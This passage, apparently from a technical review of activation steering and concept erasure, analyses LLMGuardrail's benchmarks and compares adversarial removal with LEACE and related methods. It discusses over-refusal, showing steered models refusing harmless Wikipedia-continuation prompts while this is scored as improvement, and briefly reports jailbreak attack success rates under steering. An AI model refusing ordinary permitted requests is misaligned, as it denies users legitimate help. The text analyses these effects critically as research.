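The edit multiplies the component of $r$ along $v$ by $1 + \beta$ and leaves the rest of $r$ unchanged. Chu and colleagues found that a strength $\beta$ of about 2 worked best, which roughly triples the component. With $\beta = 2$, a token whose component is −0.5 moves to −1.5, a token at 0.5 moves to 1.5, and a token at 0 stays where it is. Adding a constant 2 instead would move the token at −0.5 to 1.5.

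The projection therefore amplifies whatever lean the context already has, positive or negative. If pre-training has given a subject a negative lean and nothing else in the context outweighs it, steering triples that lean. The rest of the method is meant to remove this influence of pre-training.

The formula also gives the same edit if $v$ is replaced with $-v$, because the two minus signs cancel. Swapping the positive and negative prompts would therefore have no effect. The length of $v$ cancels as well. If adversarial training erased 99% of the difference between the prefixes, the remaining 1% would still set the direction of a full-strength edit, and it might not point the same way as the original difference.

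Such a step can still push most outputs the right way if zero is not the neutral point of the axis. Hidden states usually share a large common component, so most of them may lie on the same side of zero. Suppose prompts that a model refuses lie at 0.6 on a refusal axis and prompts that it answers lie at 0.2. A strength of 2 moves them to 1.8 and 0.6, so the answered prompts end up where the refused ones began. But the answered prompts get the smaller push, even though they need the larger one. *AdaSteer* (2025), a study of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), found that inputs opposing the refusal direction need stronger steering toward it, so its method adapts the strength to each input. It is also possible that the LLMGuardrail experiments used a different operation from the one printed in the paper.

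### Models and benchmarks

Chu and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and of Vicuna 1.5, an open chatbot built on Llama 2. They also ran some tests on a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna. They used four benchmarks. The ToxiGen sample size comes from the first version of their paper, dated May 2024.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions in 38 categories that tempt a model to repeat misconceptions | Share of answers that two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge true, and share they judge informative |
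| ToxiGen | 700 examples from a set of implicitly toxic and benign sentences about 13 minority groups | Share refused, and share that HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, labels toxic |
| BOLD | 600 openings from Wikipedia, 120 each on race, gender, religion, political ideology and profession | Mean sentiment from −1 to 1 by VADER, a sentiment scorer, and share refused |
| AdvBench | 500 harmful instructions | Share refused and share toxic |

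They identified refusals by looking for typical phrases. The rival methods included Activation Addition, the reading and contrast vectors of Zou and colleagues, and mean-centring, which averages hidden states over texts with the desired behavior and subtracts the average over general text. Another was Contrast-Consistent Search, which pairs each question with both "yes" and "no" and learns, without labels, a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

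Three more baselines retrain the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model scoring the answers. GPT-4 supplied the preference data for DPO and PPO.

### Scores on Llama 2 7B

| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | ToxiGen, toxic | BOLD, mean sentiment | AdvBench, refused |
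|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.11% | 43.57% | 0.746 | 65.58% |
| Activation Addition | 31.73% | 37.29% | 0.704 | 68.82% |
| Mean-centring | 33.62% | 30.29% | 0.899 | 70.58% |
| Reading vector | 35.41% | 30.43% | 0.855 | 80.58% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 33.30% | 25.01% | 0.873 | 77.31% |
| Contrast vector | 36.60% | 23.57% | 0.884 | 78.31% |
| SFT | 35.47% | 40.79% | 0.760 | 67.89% |
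| DPO | 38.13% | 18.02% | 0.882 | 79.05% |
| PPO | 40.05% | 13.52% | 0.890 | 81.60% |
| LLMGuardrail | 40.45% | 13.01% | 0.895 | 80.85% |

The largest gain is on ToxiGen, where the toxic share falls from 43.57% to 13.01%. On AdvBench, LLMGuardrail is only 0.27 points ahead of the reading vector, which is one or two prompts out of 500. Mean-centring has a slightly higher sentiment score than LLMGuardrail on BOLD. Results on the other models are similar. The toxic share falls by 30.7 points on the smallest Vicuna and by 28.9 on the largest, although Chu and colleagues say the benefits grow with model size.

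PPO performs about as well as LLMGuardrail. On Llama 2 13B, PPO scores better on three of the four benchmarks, with 9.62% toxic answers on ToxiGen against LLMGuardrail's 10.15%, while LLMGuardrail scores better on AdvBench. On Llama 2 7B, PPO scores better on AdvBench. Most of these differences are smaller than one percentage point. LLMGuardrail's practical advantage is that it needs neither preference data nor a reward model, though it does need its own training run.

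PPO and LLMGuardrail differ more on TruthfulQA than their combined scores suggest. On Llama 2 7B, 51.62% of PPO's answers were true and 77.59% were informative, compared with 42.31% and 95.60% of LLMGuardrail's. PPO gave more true answers on all three models in this comparison. Chu and colleagues describe the combined score as the share of answers that are both true and informative, but the numbers in their table are the two rates multiplied together, which equals that share only if truth and informativeness are independent. They probably are not, since "I have no comment" is true and uninformative. The share of answers that were both would be 29% for PPO and 38% for LLMGuardrail if every uninformative answer was true, but 52% and 42% if every true answer was informative.

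### What each component contributes

Chu and colleagues also removed or replaced one component at a time. The figures are for Llama 2 7B on ToxiGen:

| Version | Refused | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.71% | 43.57% |
| Complete method | 86.29% | 13.01% |
| Fixed middle layers instead of selected ones | 84.32% | 15.52% |
| Plain addition instead of projection | 80.84% | 19.10% |
| No debias loss | 74.34% | 25.35% |
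| No reconstruction loss | 50.86% | 49.00% |

Without the debias loss, the method is no better than the contrast vector or Contrast-Consistent Search, so its entire lead over the best rival steering methods on this benchmark comes from the adversarial training. With 700 prompts, each toxic share has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 to 1.9 points. The 12-point effect of the debias loss is well outside that range, and the effect is 13 points on Llama 2 13B. The 2.5-point gain from selecting layers could be chance.

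Without the reconstruction loss, steering did more harm than good. But the model still refused about half of the prompts, which would be unlikely if its middle layers were ruined. The block therefore seems to be used only to compute the steering vector and to be absent when the model answers users.

The ablation is good evidence that the debias loss improves the score, but it doesn't show how. The loss changes the direction of the steering vector, and the new direction could work better because it contains less of the subject's lean or because it happens to trigger more refusals. Chu and colleagues ran these comparisons on ToxiGen, BOLD and AdvBench, where refusals improve the score, but not on TruthfulQA, where a refusal is uninformative and lowers it.

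### When refusing counts as success

On ToxiGen, the share of refusals rose by 31.6 points while the toxic share fell by 30.6. The share of responses that were neither fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. The steered model therefore declined to respond more often rather than learning to discuss minority groups politely. On AdvBench, the refused and toxic responses of Llama 2 7B add up to exactly 100% with and without steering, so the toxicity figure adds no information to the refusal figure.

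Refusal is the right response to the harmful instructions in AdvBench, but BOLD's prompts are openings from Wikipedia, and most are presumably harmless. Chu and colleagues still count more refusals on BOLD as an improvement. The share of refusals rose from 35.00% to 59.55% on Vicuna 7B and from 0.45% to 8.00% on Llama 2 7B. A user who asked the model to continue an encyclopedia sentence about a profession would regard a refusal as a fault.

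A vector that only made the model more likely to refuse could produce most of these results without removing any bias. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces the effect of steering on jailbreaks to an overlap between steering vectors and the directions that control refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplifying refusal features made a model more robust against jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmark tasks, even on safe inputs. Later evaluations can detect a general increase in refusals. For example, *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* measures refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, and counts a method as better when it increases only refusals of harmful ones.

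The TruthfulQA results are the best evidence that LLMGuardrail does more than cause refusals. On Llama 2 7B, the share of true answers rose from 34.75% to 42.31%. The share of informative answers also rose, from 89.52% to 95.60%, whereas more frequent refusals would have lowered it.

The jailbreak tests again concern refusal. On Vicuna 7B, LLMGuardrail reduced the success rates of four attacks by an average of 44% in relative terms. GCG's success rate fell from 16.20% to 2.91%, but that of AutoDAN, the most successful of the four, fell only from 74.06% to 56.28%. Chu and colleagues also plotted the hidden states at layer 7. Jailbreak prompts lay near the boundary between prompts the model treats as safe and those it treats as unsafe, and steering moved them into the unsafe region. The projection formula, as printed, could do this only if the states already leaned toward the unsafe side.

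### Mean sentiment is not a gap between groups

Chu and colleagues use four benchmarks, of which only BOLD measures bias. It tests whether a model writes about some groups more favorably than others. They acknowledge this purpose but, for conciseness, report only the average sentiment over all prompts.

The average sentiment score can improve while the bias gets worse. Suppose a model's text about one group scores 0.80 and its text about another scores 0.70. The mean is 0.75 and the gap is 0.10. If steering raises the scores to 0.99 and 0.80, the mean rises to 0.895, about what LLMGuardrail achieves on Llama 2 7B, but the gap nearly doubles to 0.19. VADER also assigns 0 to neutral text, so a very high score means the text is cheerful, not neutral. Chu and colleagues don't state whether the average includes refusals. On Vicuna 7B, more than half of the responses after steering are refusals,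 so the score might largely reflect their polite wording.

### Transfer from women to five other groups

One experiment comes closer to testing the causal argument. Chu and colleagues computed the steering vector from ToxiGen prompts about women and applied it to prompts about five other groups. If the vector contained much that was specific to women, it should work poorly for the other groups. The table gives the share of responses that were toxic.

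| Target group | Llama 2 7B, no steering | Llama 2 7B, LLMGuardrail | Llama 2 13B, no steering | Llama 2 13B, LLMGuardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35.20% | 8.13% | 31.45% | 10.41% |
| Muslim | 26.11% | 23.15% | 44.63% | 18.17% |
| Native American | 21.76% | 0% | 15.51% | 0% |
| Latino | 69.66% | 42.62% | 61.50% | 25.00% |
| Jewish | 19.17% | 0% | 17.66% | 0% |

The vector lowered toxicity for every group. The 26.11% figure may be a misprint, because refused and toxic responses add up to only 80% in that case, compared with about 97% or more in the others.

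The effect still varied widely between groups. On the 7B model, steering eliminated all toxic responses about Jewish people but only 39% of those about Latinos. The gap between these groups shrank from 50 points to 43. We would expect such variation if the subject is an effect modifier, and LLMGuardrail did not remove it. The variation may also come partly from refusal rates without steering, which were 81% for prompts about Jewish people and 29% for those about Latinos, because a model that already refuses most prompts about a group has less room to improve.

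The experiment is weak evidence that the debiasing causes the transfer. LoRRA, a method of Zou and colleagues that trains small added matrices and has no debias loss, also lowered toxicity for all five groups on the 13B model. PPO came within about 4 points of LLMGuardrail for every group on the 7B model. Chu and colleagues don't report a transfer test without the debias loss, which would have shown whether that loss makes the vector less specific to women. They also give no separate result for women to compare with the other groups.

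### Later work and the missing test

LLMGuardrail appears to have no independent replication, no public code and no later study that uses it as a baseline. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same laboratory at Zhejiang University, shares two authors with the original paper and uses three of its four benchmarks. But its March 2025 version compares the new method only with Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), which applies steering vectors to social bias, compares them with prompting, fine-tuning and a method called Self-Debias. The evidence that LLMGuardrail outperforms competing methods therefore comes from its developers' own experiments.

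The original experiments also don't test whether the bias is gone. Such a test would freeze the trained block and train a new probe on its states, using prompts with the same steering prefix but different subjects. If the new probe could still predict which subjects lean toward the desired attribute, the bias would have survived. The probe from the adversarial training can't be used for this test because the block has learned to defeat it. In the first version of their paper, Chu and colleagues acknowledged that some bias might remain and that the method assumes adversarial learning can separate it from the steering signal. The published version omits this passage. Adversarial training has failed this kind of test in other work on removing information from representations.

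## Adversarial removal compared with exact linear erasure

LLMGuardrail's gradient reversal comes from image recognition. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it for domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. For example, a developer may have many labeled, computer-generated pictures of house numbers but only unlabeled photographs of real ones. A network trained on the generated pictures may rely on their clean backgrounds, which the photographs lack.

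### The game behind gradient reversal

The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a vector, a label predictor reads the digit from the vector, and a domain classifier tries to tell from the same vector whether the image is generated or real. Let $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ be the weights of the three parts, $L_y$ the label predictor's loss and $L_d$ the domain classifier's loss. The objective is

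$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

The extractor and the label predictor minimize $E$. The domain classifier maximizes it, which amounts to minimizing its own loss. This is a minimax game, and training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its own weights alone. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates for the two opponents are

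$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

Only the minus sign before $\lambda$ differs from ordinary training, and the reversal layer supplies it.

The justification is a bound from learning theory. The error on the new domain is at most the error on the old one, plus half a distance between the two sets of feature vectors, plus a constant. The domain classifier estimates that distance, since domains that are easy to tell apart are far apart. But the estimate holds only for the best classifier in a sufficiently rich family, and a badly trained one underestimates the distance.

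Gradient reversal raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5% on handwritten digits blended into photographs. A network trained on labeled examples of such images reached 98.9%. Ganin and Lempitsky wanted accuracy on the new domain, which a network can achieve while its vectors still contain information about the domain.

### What a new classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information. They trained a small recurrent network, the encoder, to turn a tweet into a vector used to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. They also trained an adversary, with gradient reversal, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the vector. The race labels are a proxy from a model of dialect and location. Each attribute was split evenly, so random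 guessing would be 50% accurate.

After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, which looks like complete success. But the attacker reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training had not used.

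| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

Adversarial training removed much of the information about race but little about gender and age, although the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case.

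Stronger adversaries helped only in part. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also ran a version closer to pre-training bias, in which race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't infer race from sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries raised its accuracy to as much as 69.4%.

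### Why one defeated adversary proves little

The adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing. Suppose the encoder represents each tweet by a single number, +1 for one group of authors and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned that positive numbers mean the first group. The reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to swap the signs. This makes the adversary wrong every time until it adapts, after which the encoder can swap the signs back. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, but a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output would be right every time.

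In the notation of the game, a failing adversary shows that $L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$ is high for the one set of weights $\theta_d$ that training happened to reach. To conclude that no classifier of this type can find the information, one needs

$$\min_{\theta_d'} L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d')$$

to be high, and a fresh probe estimates this minimum. A fresh probe that fails isn't proof either, since a different architecture or more data might succeed.

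Elazar and Goldberg found that new attackers could recover the attributes even from the encoder's training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the leakage was not limited to tweets the encoder hadn't seen. Rare words may partly explain the leakage. Tweets that the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and adversarial training may have updated the vectors for those words too seldom to remove information about the attributes.

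### Erasing a concept by projection

Linear methods aim only to stop every linear classifier from predicting the unwanted property, but they can offer guarantees. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then deletes the component of every vector along the classifier's direction. Zou and colleagues use the same projection to delete a concept. After the projection, the classifier gives every input the same score. A new classifier may still find another useful direction, so the procedure repeats until freshly trained classifiers do no better than guessing.

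Linear adversarial erasure (R-LACE) keeps the minimax game but restricts both players. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes them as a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a linear transformation of limited rank trained to prevent this.

A single projection can be enough if it removes the right direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the difference between the two groups' means, the same vector that many steering methods add. This protected word vectors against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed the similarities between other words less.

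Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the condition behind this result in *LEACE*, which is that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output on the class's mean. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If all classes share one mean, a probe can therefore do no better than one that ignores its input. Conversely, if the means differ, giving a constant probe a small weight in the direction of the difference lowers its cross-entropy loss.

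A trained block that hid the steering prefix from linear probes alone would therefore already reduce the difference of means to zero.

The theorem is about loss, so it doesn't rule out better-than-chance accuracy. Suppose one group's states are −1, −1 and 2 and the other's are 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns a constant output. But a threshold at 0 still classifies two thirds of the points correctly.

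Many edits make the means equal, including the useless one of setting every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (plus a constant) that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $W$ whitens the data, which means it rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ undoes this. In between, $P$ picks out the directions along which the class means differ. With only two groups, a mean difference $\delta$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

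$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta$$

### A case with two dimensions

Take two states from sentences about weddings, (2, 1) and (0, −1), and two from sentences about taxes, (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the overall mean is (0, 0). This gives

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

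So $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (2, -2)$ and $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta = 4$, and the LEACE edit is

$$r(x_1, x_2) = \big(x_1 - (x_1 - x_2),\; x_2\big) = (x_2, x_2)$$

| | Original | One round of nullspace projection | Deleting the mean difference | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Weddings | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Taxes | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
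| Taxes | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Difference between means | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

For nullspace projection, the example uses the classifier that separates the groups by the widest margin, whose direction is (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves the group means different, so a second round is needed. The second round deletes the only remaining direction and turns every state into (0, 0).

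The other two methods need one step each. Deleting the mean difference sets the first number to 0, whereas LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number. The two numbers tend to rise together, so the prediction is closer to the original value than 0 is.

The difference in dimensions deleted is larger in a real model. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per state. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than by guessing.

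### What remains after linear erasure

Non-linear probes give the clearest evidence that some information remains after linear removal. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of nullspace projection on word vectors to hide whether a word is associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

LEACE also leaves information about the erased attribute that an attacker can recover. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the vectors of four image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. An attacker's score was the chance that it ranked a random face with the erased attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new faces, linear attackers scored 0.54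 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

For example, if wedding states lie at 3 and −3 on some axis and tax states at 1 and −1, both means are 0, so linear probes learn nothing, but a probe that measures the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they may use information that a linear probe at the edited layer can't detect. Belrose and colleagues therefore also fitted LEACE at every layer in sequence, each time on the states produced by the earlier edits.

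*Shielded Representations* (2023) attempts non-linear erasure by replacing the linear classifier in nullspace projection with a neural network and projecting along its gradients. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the vector, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the property in encrypted form.

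Linear erasure also improved fairness less than its guarantee suggests. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, from which a classifier predicts the person's profession. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicts the right profession. Erasure lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and reduced accuracy by two points. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose back to 0.158. One possible reason, which Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated, is that a whole dataset can be free of linear information about gender while the biographies of nurses alone still contain some.

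### Moving one group onto the other

Erasure removes a distinction, which is not always what steering needs. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model that can't tell toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. Their affine steering edits only the states that have the unwanted concept and moves them toward the rest. "Affine" means that the edit multiplies a state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They proved that the smallest such edit that makes the two means equal is a plain shift,

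$$h' = h + \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}$$

This gives the difference-of-means vector a theoretical basis, but only when the strength is 1 and states that already have the target concept stay unchanged.

A second version also matches the covariances. For a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$h' = \mu_{\text{target}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{source}}}\,(h - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

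In the example with weddings at 3 and −3 and taxes at 1 and −1, a shift does nothing because both means are already 0. Matching the spread as well divides the wedding states by 3, which makes the two groups identical. In general, the only non-linear information this version removes is in the covariances.

Singh and colleagues tested both versions on the biographies, refitting the profession classifier after each edit. A small network predicted which biographies were about men, with 96.8% accuracy, and the edit moved the representations of those biographies toward those of the women's. The table gives the gap between men and women, with the profession classifier's accuracy in brackets.

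| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Matching means | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

On Llama 2, making the means equal hardly changed the gap, but also matching the covariances cut it by about 40%. Much of the gender information the classifier could use was evidently not in the means.

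To reduce toxicity, they edited GPT-2 Large's last-layer state at each generated token, but only if the state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores fell from 0.39 to 0.33 when they matched the means, and to 0.29 when they also matched the covariances. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first method and 30.7 with the second. DExperts, a rival method, reached a toxicity score of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2, but requires extra training.

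### When the unwanted property is correlated with the target

Suppose a happiness score is 1 for happy texts and 0 for unhappy ones, whatever the subject, and that 90% of wedding texts but only 10% of tax texts are happy. The average score is then 0.9 for weddings and 0.1 for taxes. Erasing the topic forces these averages to be equal. If happy and unhappy texts on the same subject are to stay 1 apart, every wedding text has to drop by 0.8 relative to the tax texts:

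| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, weddings | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unhappy, weddings | 0 | −0.8 |
| Happy, taxes | 1 | 1 |
| Unhappy, taxes | 0 | 0 |

The score treated both subjects alike before, and erasure has given it a bias against weddings.

He and colleagues proved that, in general, if the property and the target are correlated, a representation with no linear information about the property, either overall or among examples with the same target value, also has none about the target. They demonstrated a loss of target information on chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the property to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered a linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

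Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the mean differences that remain among images with the same diagnosis, much as the analyst in the fire example compares only fires of the same size. With this method, the score for collapsed lungs stayed at 0.865. Attackers who knew the diagnosis detected the tube about equally well after either method, scoring 0.767 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE. On the face images, task-conditional LEACE helped only where the two attributes were strongly correlated. He and colleagues did not test language models.

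A difference-of-means vector needs this conditional version. If wedding and tax texts have the same mean state among happy texts, and also among unhappy texts, then any mix of subjects gives the same happiness vector. The difference between the happy and unhappy means is also the same for both subjects, which rules out the interaction that can bias matched pairs. If the wedding and tax means are equal only over all texts, the vector can still depend on the mix of subjects, and the difference can still vary by subject.

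*No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) also compares groups within one class. For a classifier that recognizes waterbirds partly by the water behind them, it takes the difference between the mean representations of the same kind of bird on common and uncommon backgrounds, then removes that direction. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 62.5% to 76.5% with one direction used throughout the network, and to 84.0% with a separate direction for each layer and position. On another dataset, where the classifier predicts gender from faces, separate directions lowered the worst group's accuracy from 74.3% to about 50%. The paper measures only accuracy, so it is unknown whether a newly trained probe could still detect the background.

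*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes another approach, which is to protect the target explicitly. Its method, SPLICE (called SPLINCE in later papers), adds a second requirement to LEACE, that the covariance between the vectors and the target stay exactly as it was. This is impossible if the property and the target lie along the same direction. Holstege and colleagues also proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights). The extra requirement matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it does in steering.

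They tested this on the last layer of Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured what makes the model continue with "he" rather than "she". Each profession has a stereotype score (high for plumbers, low for nurses) and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which one more point on each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

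| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove the stereotype but overcorrect slightly. Their factors are below 1, which means that a stereotypically male profession now makes "he" a little less likely. SPLICE retains more of the factual influence than LEACE but still changes it, with its factor rising by about half on Llama 2 and falling by about 30% on Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where activation steering usually intervenes.

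## A planted topic bias and its removal

LEACE and similar methods need labels for the property they erase. To remove a wedding bias from a happiness vector, someone has to suspect the bias and label the texts that mention weddings. Often nobody knows which subject, style or format has biased a steering vector. Mean-centring and contrastive covariance steering avoid such labels by comparing the target texts with other texts.

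### Subtracting the common offset

Hidden states share a large offset from zero, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each state from a set of target texts as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Here $f$ is the direction of the wanted behavior, $b$ is the common offset, and $v_i$ is everything specific to one text. If the $v_i$ are independent and centered on zero, they cancel in the average over many texts, which leaves $\alpha f + b$. The average over a broad sample of training text is roughly $b$. Mean-centring subtracts this average from the other, leaving roughly $\alpha f$. It doesn't require an opposite behavior, so it also works for attributes without an obvious opposite, such as the fantasy genre.

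The offset can obscure the behavior. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up the tokens closest to each average. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and science fiction gave "interstellar". In another test, they steered GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to perform simple tasks without examples in the prompt. At layer 15, centring raised the average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in the offset between layers did not seem to predict where it would help.

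Mean-centring removes only what the target texts share with text in general. If 90% of the happy texts are about weddings, the average of the $v_i$ points toward weddings instead of being zero, and collecting more texts with the same imbalance does not change that.

### Filtering the vector through other concepts

Contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues proposed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also starts by subtracting an average. It requires texts for several concepts, for example seven emotions, and treats each concept as a class. It averages the hidden states over the tokens of each text, so every text gives one vector $h$. With $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$ and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of classes, the grand mean and the displacement of a class are

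$$\mu_G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mu_c, \qquad \delta_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$$

The displacement $\delta_t$ of the target class $t$ could already serve as a steering vector. To find out which parts of it to keep, the method computes a scatter matrix for every class from its $n_c$ texts:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} (h_{c,i} - \mu_G)(h_{c,i} - \mu_G)^{\top} = \Sigma_c + \delta_c \delta_c^{\top}$$

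For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^{\top} S_c\, u$ is the average squared distance of the class's texts from the grand mean along $u$. It is large if the texts differ from one another along $u$, which the covariance $\Sigma_c$ measures, or if the class as a whole is far from the grand mean along $u$.

The method then rewards the scatter of the target and penalizes the average scatter of the other classes, $\mathcal{N}_t$, with a weight $r$:

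$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c, \qquad W_t = \underset{W^{\top}W = I_k}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{tr}(W^{\top} A_t W)$$

The columns of $W_t$ are $k$ perpendicular directions along which the reward minus the penalty is greatest in total. No search is necessary, because a standard theorem identifies them as the eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) The last step projects the displacement onto these directions and discards the rest:

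$$v_t = W_t W_t^{\top} \delta_t$$

At run time, the method scales $v_t$ to a chosen fraction of each hidden state's length and adds it to that state at a single layer. The method requires no training or topic labels. It assumes that if texts about other concepts also vary along a direction, that direction is probably irrelevant to the target.

### A case with two numbers

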